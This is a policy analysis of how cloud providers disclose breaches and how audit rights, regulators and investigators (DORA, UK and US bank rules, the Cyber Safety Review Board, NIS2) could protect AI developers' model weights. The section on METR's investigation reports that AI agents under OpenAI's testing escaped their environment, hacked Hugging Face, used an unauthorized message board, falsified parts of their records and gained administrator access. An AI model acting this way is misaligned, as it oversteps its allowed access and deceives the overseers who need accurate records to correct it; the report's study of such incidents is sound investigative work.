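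In October 2025 Morris refused to dismiss the consumers' claims against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and LendingTree, a loan-comparison company (Grande, 2025, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*). ("MDL" stands for multidistrict litigation, a group of similar cases before one judge.) That December, at the parties' joint request, he ended the claims against Snowflake by people whose data had been stolen from two retailers, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus. AT&T won final approval in October 2026 for a $177 million settlement covering the Snowflake theft and a separate incident, according to Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd*. Blast Audit's *Snowflake 2024* puts the share for the Snowflake theft at $28 million. None of these rulings decides whether Snowflake was negligent.

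An AI developer whose weights were stolen would be in Ticketmaster's position rather than a ticket buyer's, and its contract would probably limit what it could recover from the provider. It might also have to hand over its own files. In July 2026 Morris ordered Ticketmaster to produce material from its investigation of the breach and fined it $5,000 for its conduct over the request, according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*.

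### Oracle's two obsolete servers

In March 2025 an unidentified hacker offered to sell data supposedly taken from Oracle Cloud's login servers and claimed to have six million records. Oracle said there had been "no breach of Oracle Cloud," but samples of the data turned out to be genuine, according to ThaiCERT's *Oracle Notifies Customers Following Data Breach Allegedly Involving Cloud Credentials*.

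Within two weeks, however, Oracle was privately telling some customers that a hacker had broken into a computer system and stolen old login credentials, and that the FBI and CrowdStrike were investigating, according to a Bloomberg News story summarized in Reuters' *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*. SecurityWeek noted that these first notices were reportedly verbal. A verbal notice is of little use to a customer's security team, which has no text to examine or compare with the provider's later statements.

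In written notices on April 7, Oracle stated "unequivocally" that Oracle Cloud, "also known as Oracle Cloud Infrastructure or OCI," had not suffered a security breach. It acknowledged that a hacker had taken and published user names from "two obsolete servers that were never a part of OCI," as quoted in Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach*. It said the hacker had not exposed usable passwords.

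Oracle calls an older generation of its cloud services Oracle Classic. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that separating "Oracle Cloud" from "Oracle Classic" might confuse customers. Oracle denied a breach of Oracle Cloud but admitted that a hacker had taken customers' user names from the older services. If "Oracle Cloud" means only Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), Oracle's denials could all be literally true. If Oracle had used one name for both generations, its denial would have contradicted its admission.

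The distinction had some value, since a developer with weights on OCI would want to know that the intruder had not reached OCI's machines. But Oracle could have said so in March while admitting that someone had broken into two older servers. Customers who had moved from the old service to the new one and kept their passwords needed that admission more than the denial. Oracle's notice also gave customers only its conclusions, whereas Snowflake had at least published CrowdStrike's final report.

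### Two kinds of theft from Salesforce customers

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their own customers. In 2025 thieves took data from many of these companies in two ways, only one of which resembled the Snowflake thefts. In that one, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, callers posed as IT support and persuaded employees to give them access. As at Snowflake, the thieves got in through users at the client companies, without needing to break into the provider.

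The other campaign involved no such mistake by the customers' staff. Many companies had connected Salesforce to Drift, a website chatbot made by Salesloft. Drift held OAuth tokens that let it read each company's Salesforce records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Between about August 8 and 18, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers, then searched it for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud.

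Krebs on Security (2025) found that Salesloft's first alert, on August 20, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but gave no sign that anyone had stolen tokens. Customers learned of the theft from Google on August 26. Two days later, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) warned in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that tokens for other services connected to Drift might be compromised too. The breach was Salesloft's, so Salesforce could truthfully say that its platform had no flaw, and its customers could say the same of their passwords.

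### A test for whose breach it is

An intrusion is the provider's breach if the intruder got in with something the provider was supposed to protect, such as a signing key, a technician's login or the software that separates customers, or reached systems that no customer's login could open. It is the customer's breach if the intruder used a login the customer had lost and went no further than that login allowed. The system's name and age don't matter. Poor default settings can make a provider partly to blame for a customer's breach, and a court may make it pay, but the breach is still the customer's because the intruder did not enter the provider's own systems.

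| Case | What the intruder used | Whose breach | Who should tell the customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm-0558 | Microsoft's signing key | Microsoft's | Microsoft, under its contract |
| Midnight Blizzard's use of emailed keys | Customers' keys, copied from Microsoft's mailboxes | Microsoft's first, then also the customer's | Microsoft, though its contract may not cover every email |
| Snowflake | Passwords stolen from users' computers | The customers' | Probably nobody, under terms like AWS's; Snowflake did so anyway |
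| Oracle | Access to two old servers | Oracle's, if it ran the servers | Oracle, if its contract covers login data |
| Salesforce, by phone | Access that employees gave to a caller | The customers' | Probably nobody, under terms like AWS's |
| Salesforce, through Drift | Tokens in Salesloft's keeping | Salesloft's | Salesloft, under its own contract |

The customer usually cannot apply this test alone because the provider has most of the evidence, and the provider has a financial interest in the answer. A developer should therefore ask which credential or flaw the intruder used, where the intruder got it, whether the same thing happened to other customers, and which logs support the provider's conclusion.

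A better contract would require notice regardless of whose security failed. The GDPR already does this for personal data, since a processor must report a breach to its customer without first settling that question. The invented clause between Harrow and Linden does the same by covering any unauthorised access to Linden's data. If an infostealer took an engineer's password and the thief used it to download Linden's weights, Harrow would owe notice once it confirmed the theft, just as if the thief had used a technician's login. Harrow could fairly object that it often can't recognise a thief who logs in with a valid password, but Snowflake could see the same group at work across many accounts, which no single customer could.

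## Audit rights that financial regulators secured over cloud providers, 2019 to 2026

Banks rent machines from the same cloud providers as AI developers, but they can demand inspections that most customers can't get under the standard terms. The authority that licenses a bank can send inspectors into the bank's own data center. Moving accounts to rented machines would have put them out of the inspectors' reach, so regulators let banks use the cloud for important work only if the contract included certain clauses. A provider that refused would have lost most of the banking industry as customers. Linden, the fictional AI developer, has less leverage because a provider that refuses it a clause loses only one customer.

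Bank managers also had personal reasons to insist on audit rights. SIFMA's *Navigating Regulatory Challenges in Cloud Services Agreements* (2024), a guide for financial firms negotiating with cloud providers, warns that regulators may treat a technology failure as a failure of the firm's management. British regulators can also hold individual executives to account. In 2023 one of them fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose botched move to a new computer system in 2018 locked customers out of their accounts.

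### From the 2019 guidelines to DORA's contract terms

In February 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common guidance for national bank supervisors, published guidelines on outsourcing, effective that September. A bank's contract to outsource a critical or important function had to give the bank and its supervisor full access to the provider's relevant premises, systems and data, and unrestricted rights to inspect and audit. The bank could share an audit with other customers or use the provider's certificates and assurance reports. For critical or important functions, it could not rely on those documents alone indefinitely and had to keep the right to do its own audit.

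The EU turned much of this into law with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025. DORA covers not only banks but also insurers, investment firms, stock exchanges and others. The EBA published replacement guidelines in September 2026 that leave computing services to DORA, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

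Article 30 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022), lists what a financial firm's contract with a computing provider must contain. Every such contract must oblige the provider to help when an incident affects the service, either for free or at a price the two sides agreed before the incident.

A contract that supports a critical or important function must also give the firm, a third party it appoints and the firm's supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit." They may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations, and no other clause may limit these rights in practice.

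The same article lets the two sides agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. A provider could make that argument about most inspections of machines that many customers share, and offer documents or a supervised demonstration instead. Some firms found even the qualified right too broad. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, published a question from someone who called the word "unrestricted" very troublesome and thought it conflicted with other rules.

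Article 30 is weaker on notice. The contract must require the provider to report developments that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service at the agreed level. An intruder can copy a file without slowing the service, so the provider could argue that it had nothing to report. A bank can negotiate a broader clause, and has good reason to, because DORA requires it to report a major incident, which can include a serious loss of confidential data, to its supervisor within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The bank will struggle to complete that report if the provider's notice of a theft is vague.

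### Europe's power to inspect the providers

DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the most important providers directly. Financial firms must keep registers of their computing contracts, which the three European financial authorities used to identify the suppliers the industry depended on most, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities-markets authority. On November 18, 2025, the authorities named 19 companies. These include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data-center operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial-technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

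The authority in charge of a provider, its Lead Overseer, can get much closer to the evidence of an intrusion than an ordinary customer can. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, it can:

- demand incident reports and security audits;
- examine and copy the provider's records and data;
- request records of data traffic;
- send inspectors to the provider's premises.

Traffic records are where an investigator would look for a terabyte leaving the network in the middle of the night.

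A provider that refuses a request for information or access can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months. The penalty does not apply to the overseer's recommendations, but a provider has 60 days to accept those or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer can say so publicly, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service.

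These powers are narrower outside the EU. The overseer may inspect premises in a non-EU country only if it cannot do its job through the provider's European operations, the provider consents and that country's authorities do not object. During these visits, its inspectors may read and copy records but may not use their power to request traffic records. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported that the authorities' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Such limits would matter a great deal for frontier models because American developers keep many of their weights in the United States.

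The European Supervisory Authorities spent the rest of 2025 assembling examination teams and drafting a plan for 2026, according to their *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The EBA is Lead Overseer for all 19 companies. The authorities do not appear to have published any inspection findings by early December 2026. Unpublished findings may exist, because under DORA the overseer sends its recommendations to the provider and the banks' supervisors, who then tell the banks about the risks. A customer outside finance is told nothing unless the overseer publicly names a provider for ignoring its recommendations.

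Financial firms reported 3,383 major ICT-related incidents in 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). Failures involving third parties caused almost a third of them, as PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* notes, but only 10% of the incidents were related to cybersecurity, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. System failures and external events were the main causes. The count omits undetected thefts, so it probably understates the share of intrusions, but it helps explain why financial regulators think first about outages.

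### Britain's duty to tell affected firms

Britain's regime also grew out of worry about outages. The Treasury found that more than 65% of UK organizations rely on the same four cloud providers, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate suppliers as "critical third parties" if their failure could hit many financial firms at once. The first four designations, effective July 13, 2026, covered the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority oversee only the systemic services that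 these nine companies sell to the financial sector.

A designated provider must report serious incidents to the regulators and to the affected firms. The FCA's definition of a *CTP operational incident* covers serious disruption to a service and events in which the confidentiality of firms' assets "is or may be seriously and adversely impacted." A theft can therefore count even if it is unconfirmed and the service never stops.

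If Harrow, the invented provider, were designated and Linden were a British bank, Harrow would probably have had to report soon after it found the intruder in its technician's account, rather than two weeks later when it confirmed the theft. The account could open customers' disks, so the intruder might well have compromised their data. Harrow's lawyers could reply that an intrusion into one technician's account did not yet amount to a possible *serious* impact.

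The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Incident Reporting* (2025) rules require a provider to report an incident in three stages. The first report is due "as soon as is practicable" and gives the incident's nature and extent, when the provider detected it, its cause if known, and a contact for affected firms. The provider must send updates when circumstances change significantly. After resolving the incident, it must describe the root causes, the chance of a recurrence and its steps to prevent one. The rules set no deadline in hours and do not expressly require a list of the files an intruder opened. They do require the provider to tell the customer as well as the government, unlike the American rule on public-company disclosure.

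### American examiners and the 36-hour rule

The United States gave its bank regulators access to suppliers much earlier, through the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank pays another company to perform certain services, federal regulators may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. This power does not depend on the bank's contract or on the government first designating the supplier. After examining a major supplier, regulators send its client banks part of the report, which the banks must keep confidential.

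Since May 2022, the regulators' incident rule has required a bank to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded its operations, or is reasonably likely to. The bank's service providers have no 36-hour limit, but they must notify each affected bank "as soon as possible" after determining that an incident has materially disrupted or degraded their services for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to.

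If an intruder copied a bank's trading software from a provider's storage system without slowing the bank's services, the provider would not have to notify the bank under this rule. Separate guidance from 2005 says a bank's contracts should require suppliers to report unauthorized access to customer information, but trading software contains none. Model weights would fall into the same gap.

| Rules | Must the provider tell a bank that an intruder copied its file, if the service keeps running? | Who may inspect the provider? |
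| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: DORA | Not clearly; the bank can negotiate a broader clause | The bank, its supervisor and, for designated providers, the Lead Overseer |
| UK: critical third parties | Yes, if the provider is designated and the effect on the bank's data is or may be serious | The regulators, and banks under their own contracts |
| US: bank-service rules | Not under the 36-hour rule; contracts should cover data about the bank's customers | Federal bank regulators, and banks whose contracts allow it |

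### What the auditors see

Few banks have the staff to audit a company like Amazon properly, so European banks and insurers have pooled their audits. Deutsche Börse, the German stock-exchange operator, started the best-known pool, the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, in 2017. The group's members send their own auditors, agree on which controls to test, question the provider's experts and examine evidence. All members can use the resulting report.

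Pooling audits resolves much of the providers' complaint about the number of visits. Grouping customers in pools of 50 would cut the number of audit teams from about 55 a day, for 10,000 separate visits, to about one. However, the pools keep their reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors have ever found an intrusion.

Regulators had limited access on their early visits. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April and asked about resilience and backup systems. An Amazon employee accompanied them, and they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away.

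A few weeks earlier, a former Amazon engineer had copied personal data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One's storage on AWS by exploiting a badly configured firewall in the bank's own account. Capital One was heavily regulated and had the right logs, but it did not notice the theft until July, when a stranger emailed it a tip. It then searched the logs and confirmed the theft within days. The theft reflects little on the examiners, who were looking at Amazon's systems and not at one customer's settings.

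Banks say they cannot see enough of what their cloud providers do. A US Treasury report on cloud services in finance, published in February 2023, listed insufficient transparency from providers among the main problems and found that smaller firms had less power to negotiate. In 2026, 21 months after DORA took effect, Liber and a colleague wrote in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* that customers of cloud software companies often have limited visibility into their suppliers' security.

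Timing also limits what an audit can find. Suppose auditors visit once a year, read every log the provider still has and recognize any intruder in them, which is far more than real auditors manage. If the provider deletes its logs after 90 days, an intrusion on a random day of the year would have about a one-in-four chance of showing up. If the provider kept logs for a full year, the auditors would find the intrusion, but on average six months late.

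Auditors are better at finding weaknesses that persist, such as an old signing key that still works or a test account with no second proof of identity. Outside firms regularly audited Microsoft's cloud while the company's 2016 key stayed in service, though those audits may not have covered its consumer identity system. An inspector with a broader right of access and a list of all keys might have caught the key. A right to inspect can therefore prevent some intrusions and give a customer a way to investigate one it already suspects, but it is a poor way to discover intrusions.

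### Could AI developers get the same rights?

The contract terms would be the easiest part to copy. All three big providers already offer financial customers separate terms with audit and inspection rights, so the wording already exists. Linden would want most of what Article 30 provides: help with incidents at a price agreed beforehand, the right to send an outside expert, and the right to copy documents. It should also ask for the logs that concern its own storage, which Article 30 does not spell out. For notice, it would do better to borrow the British definition, replacing "firm" with "customer." The bank rules on exit plans and recovery times would be less useful against theft.

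A large developer might negotiate these rights without a regulator, since it spends more with its hosts than most banks do. Anthropic and OpenAI may already have them in private contracts. But a developer that needs chips quickly may accept whatever security terms come with them. It may also care less about theft than the public would want, because some of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the company. This is the main argument for making the rights compulsory, as regulators did for banks, whose failures also hurt other people.

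No supervisor can refuse AI developers a license if their cloud contracts lack the right clauses, as bank supervisors can with banks. Financial authorities are interested in AI developers as providers rather than as cloud customers. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria for critical providers in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The authorities have not yet designated any AI developers or set a timetable for doing so.

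Designation would make a developer such as Anthropic a supplier for the authorities to inspect, without giving it new rights as a customer of Amazon. It could still help indirectly, because the Lead Overseer can make recommendations about subcontracting and demand information about companies to which a designated provider has outsourced its operations, which would include a developer's cloud hosts. Banks that buy AI models directly from a developer will also want some of their audit rights to cover the machines those models run on. SIFMA advises financial firms to consider "flow down" clauses, which oblige a supplier to impose the same terms on its own suppliers. A developer that has promised its bank customers an inspection has a good reason to demand one from its host.

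The list of critical providers would still miss some hosts of model weights. Neither CoreWeave nor TensorWave, which rent out AI chips, is among the 19 companies on the EU's list, because the authorities chose them by how much financial firms depend on them. The American approach would cover such hosts better, because a law modeled on the Bank Service Company Act could let whatever agency regulated AI developers examine any host's work as if the developer did it on its own premises. The examiners would need funding. The EU charges the providers fees, and British regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

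The providers would object more strongly to inspections by AI developers than they did to inspections by banks. OpenAI, unlike Deutsche Börse, competes with Google, and an OpenAI engineer inspecting a Google data center could learn a great deal about its chips. Google's standard terms already let it reject an auditor that competes with it. The objection is sound, but developers could address most of it by appointing an independent expert, as Article 30 lets banks do. Using a government examiner would also address most of it, because the examiner could inspect the systems that all customers share without reporting one company's secrets to another.

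Inspectors also add to the risk they are supposed to reduce, because a foreign intelligence service could target the laptops and logins of any team allowed to enter the building or read the records. This risk seemed acceptable for banks' data, which supervisors had always seen. For model weights, a sensible rule would give inspectors the logs and machine configurations but no way to read the weights themselves.

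## The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025 and who investigates cloud breaches now

Financial inspectors work for the benefit of banks and mostly keep their findings confidential. For about three years, the United States also had the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major intrusions and published the results. Only its inquiry revealed that Microsoft had left customers with an explanation of the Storm-0558 key theft that the company knew was unsupported.

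President Joe Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, after the SolarWinds hacking campaign, and its first members, a mix of federal officials and private experts, joined in February 2022. CISA managed and funded the board, according to MeriTalk. It completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs; the hacking group Lapsus$; and the Microsoft intrusion.

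The board could not subpoena testimony or documents. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) explains that the board could review only incidents assigned by the president, the secretary of homeland security or the director of CISA. A cloud customer who doubted its provider's account of an incident could not bring the case to the board.

### The dismissals of January 2025

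On January 20, 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources," according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). The memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. But the board lost its non-government members, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). Gizmodo's *Trump’s DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* quoted a message telling them they were welcome to reapply.

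Cutting the board can't have saved much money, since its outside members were unpaid. A former adviser to the department, writing in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), called the dismissals "based solely on politics" and predicted that new committees would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. But Huffman dismissed every committee at once, so the memo alone is weak evidence that he was targeting this board.

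In late 2024 the board began reviewing the hacking of nine American telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The review ended when the board's members were dismissed, and the board never published a report on it. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which a government-industry group would write voluntary security practices for telecom companies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The group would have no board report on the Salt Typhoon hacks to work from.

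Troy Edgar, the department's deputy secretary, told senators in February 2025 that the department planned to bring the board back "at the right time," according to Cybersecurity Dive. That May, Warner and three other Democratic senators urged it to reinstate the board immediately. Andrew Garbarino, a senior House Republican on cybersecurity, wanted a review of the board's structure first. By late November 2026, the department had named no new members.

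### Conflicts of interest, voluntary cooperation and SolarWinds

Garbarino complained that nothing prevented conflicts of interest. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft, and the board's report compared Google's identity system favorably with Microsoft's. Adkins did not take part in the Microsoft review. Her replacement for it, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft rival, but left that company in 2020. The board therefore managed conflicts under its own rules, but outsiders could not check how well those rules worked. The criticism does little to discredit the Microsoft report, because Microsoft's president later accepted responsibility for every issue in it.

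The lack of subpoena power probably mattered less in that case than it seems. Microsoft cooperated. A subpoena could not have recovered logs the company had not kept, and it probably would not have overcome the company's claim of legal privilege. The power would matter more against a provider that refused to talk, though even a cooperative company may answer more fully if it knows the investigator can compel an answer.

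The board's failure to review SolarWinds is harder to defend. Biden ordered it to begin with that campaign, but it reviewed Log4j instead. The department said others had already studied SolarWinds closely. ProPublica reported in 2024 that a review could have drawn attention to a weakness in a Microsoft identity product that the Russian hackers had exploited after entering some victims' networks. Nobody can know whether a report in 2022 would have led Microsoft to check its old signing keys before Storm-0558 used one. But officials who can withhold a case from an investigator can protect a company, or themselves, from an embarrassing report.

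### What an air-accident investigator has that the board lacked

Biden's advisers modeled the board on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates civil air accidents. The president appoints the NTSB's five full-time members, and the Senate confirms them. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and the law requires it to investigate without waiting for an assignment.

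The NTSB's job is to find causes, not to decide who should pay. Federal law keeps its final reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute their wording. Victims can still sue, and they can use the facts that NTSB investigators gathered. The NTSB also publishes its work during investigations. At a hearing on the crash of a UPS cargo plane, it promised that staff would present the final report at a public meeting, so that people could see who was investigating and how (NTSB, 2026).

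The National Transportation Safety Board needs engineers who know the aircraft, and many of them work for the manufacturer. To limit conflicts of interest, it admits companies to an investigation as "parties" that supply technical staff but not lawyers, and its own employees write the analysis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, let people from industry vote on the findings.

Some people doubted from the beginning that the NTSB model would transfer to cybersecurity. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported that Jim Langevin, then a Democratic congressman, questioned whether it could work in a largely unregulated field. Another critic thought the timelines alone made it almost impossible. There is a fairly good answer to the second objection, because the board took about seven months to review the Microsoft intrusion, while the NTSB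 often needs more than a year to investigate a crash.

Langevin's objection is more serious. Regulations require airliners to carry flight recorders, and airlines must report accidents immediately and preserve the wreckage. Cloud providers have no general duty of this kind, so an investigator with a subpoena might find that the logs were gone. The NTSB has the same problem with evidence its rules don't cover. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, the agency asked for video of the factory work on that panel. Boeing had already recorded over the footage, as it routinely did after 30 days.

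### Three attempts to write a successor into law

DHS saw weaknesses in the board early and sent Congress a draft bill to address them. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have let the board take up a case by a two-thirds vote of its members, barred outside members from any case in which their employer had a financial interest, and barred the use of the board's reports in damages suits.

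Under the draft, the board would first ask a company for documents. If the company volunteered them, plaintiffs could not obtain the submission, regulators could not punish the company based on it alone, and the public could not request it. If the company refused, the board's federal members could approve a subpoena by a two-thirds vote, and the documents would lose those protections, so a company would do better to cooperate early.

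For a theft of model weights, the draft bill's most useful clause would give the board the status of a "governmental entity" under an existing law on stored communications. The board could then order a provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable for another 90. This could stop a provider from deleting its remaining logs on schedule while investigators prepared their questions, though it would not recover logs already deleted. Congress did not pass the bill. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a January 2024 hearing on the board's performance, a year before its members were dismissed.

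In September 2026 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). It would copy the NTSB closely, with five Senate-confirmed members, subpoena power, and a rule against assigning legal fault. It would have its own engineers and forensic experts and could examine near misses. But it would mainly investigate attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. If human spies stole a private developer's weights from a cloud provider, the board might have to argue that the provider's data center was critical infrastructure before it could investigate.

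On November 17 Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, according to Hanson. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected the bill to a run of technology outages that month, none of which officials had attributed to hackers. Unlike Markey's bill, it has support from both parties, but a board inside CISA would be awkwardly placed to judge CISA's own part in an incident, and the agency was a participant in the Storm-0558 case.

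Both bills went to committee. Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, must start again.

### Who would investigate a break-in today

Suppose an intruder gets into Harrow, the invented cloud provider, and may have copied Linden's weights. Several bodies could investigate, but none would focus mainly on whether the weights were copied.

| Investigator | Can it force Harrow to hand over records? | Would Linden see the findings? |
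| --- | --- | --- |
| A security firm that Harrow hires | No; Harrow decides what the firm sees | Only if Harrow shares them |
| CISA | Mostly not; it offers help and advice | Perhaps as general public warnings |
| FBI | Yes, with a warrant or a grand-jury subpoena | Seldom in full, though it may warn Linden as a victim |
| A federal agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) | Yes, on matters that concern that agency | Only if the agency was also a customer and the report is public |
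| A congressional committee | Yes, by subpoena | If the committee publishes them |
| A court, if Linden sues | Yes, by a judge's order | Yes, but possibly years later |

In practice the hired firm usually does most of the investigating. Lawyers often commission its report so that the document counts as preparation for a lawsuit and stays confidential. In 2020, however, a court made Capital One give plaintiffs Mandiant's report on the theft from its AWS storage, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The ruling gave other companies a reason to ask their investigators to write less down.

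Rosenzweig (2026) noted in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that in November 2026 the White House had no national cyber director and CISA had been without a leader since January 2025. He called the companies' explanations of that month's outages self-serving, though perhaps accurate, which is also true of most reports companies write about their own failures.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The fullest outside investigation of 2026 was done without government backing. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others. OpenAI then invited METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate. The two agreed on terms on July 29, and OpenAI's own 37-page report and the 91-page outside report both came out on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical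 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six after two further invitations. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Investigators usually have only the victim's logs after an intrusion, but this time they could read the intruders' own reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and thoughts, along with messages the agents had sent one another, and METR questioned nine OpenAI researchers. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 of the agents' records, which OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided a much fuller set,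 and METR revised its report substantially. METR estimated that the final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved. OpenAI set the period under study, June 26 to July 13. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. They also excluded the extent of the security compromise, so a developer with private weights on Hugging Face could not learn from METR whether the agents had reached those weights. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the removed information was important to its conclusions.

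METR's period began too late to include an important event. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May, a month before the period began, and did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI disclosed this itself, so the dates didn't conceal it. But METR had no mandate to ask why the warning had gone unheeded, which is probably the first question an air-accident investigator would have asked.

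METR acknowledged weaknesses in its evidence. The records were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its AI assistants had misled it. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. METR found no sign of larger tampering, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that held their messages, and a day later OpenAI made the copy that METR studied.

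METR also acknowledged that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it had kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It stood by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not need to worry about being invited back.

METR itself has called for fuller independent investigations that would trace the misbehavior to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the same access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, required by law if necessary.

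Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had asked OpenAI to release its logs. OpenAI referred him to its own publications and METR's report. Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs. Companies don't have to comply with a letter from one congressman, but a committee can compel them with a subpoena. On December 2, House Democrats signaled that they plan to investigate AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*), while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

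## Reports to governments: NIS2, CIRCIA and the laws that name model weights, 2022 to 2026

American investigators usually learn of a break-in only if someone chooses to report it. Since 2022, Europe and the United States have passed laws requiring companies to report serious intrusions to a public agency, usually within days. General cybersecurity laws cover cloud providers, power companies and hospitals, while frontier developers fall under newer AI rules, some of which mention model weights by name. Nearly all of these reports go to government agencies, so an agency could know for weeks that an intruder got into Harrow's systems while Linden, whose weights were stored there, knew nothing.

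### Europe's 24-hour warning

NIS2, the EU's second directive on network and information security, dates from December 2022. It covers medium-sized and large companies in 18 sectors, including cloud providers and data-center operators. EU countries had until October 17, 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late.

A provider that suffers a "significant incident" must report it to a national authority or to the country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Under the text on EUR-Lex, it must send:

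- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, indicating whether it suspects a malicious act;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of the damage and any technical traces of the intruder;
- a final report within a month of that notification, with a detailed description and the likely root cause.

The CSIRT should reply within a day where possible, and must give technical help if the provider asks. Large cloud providers can face fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

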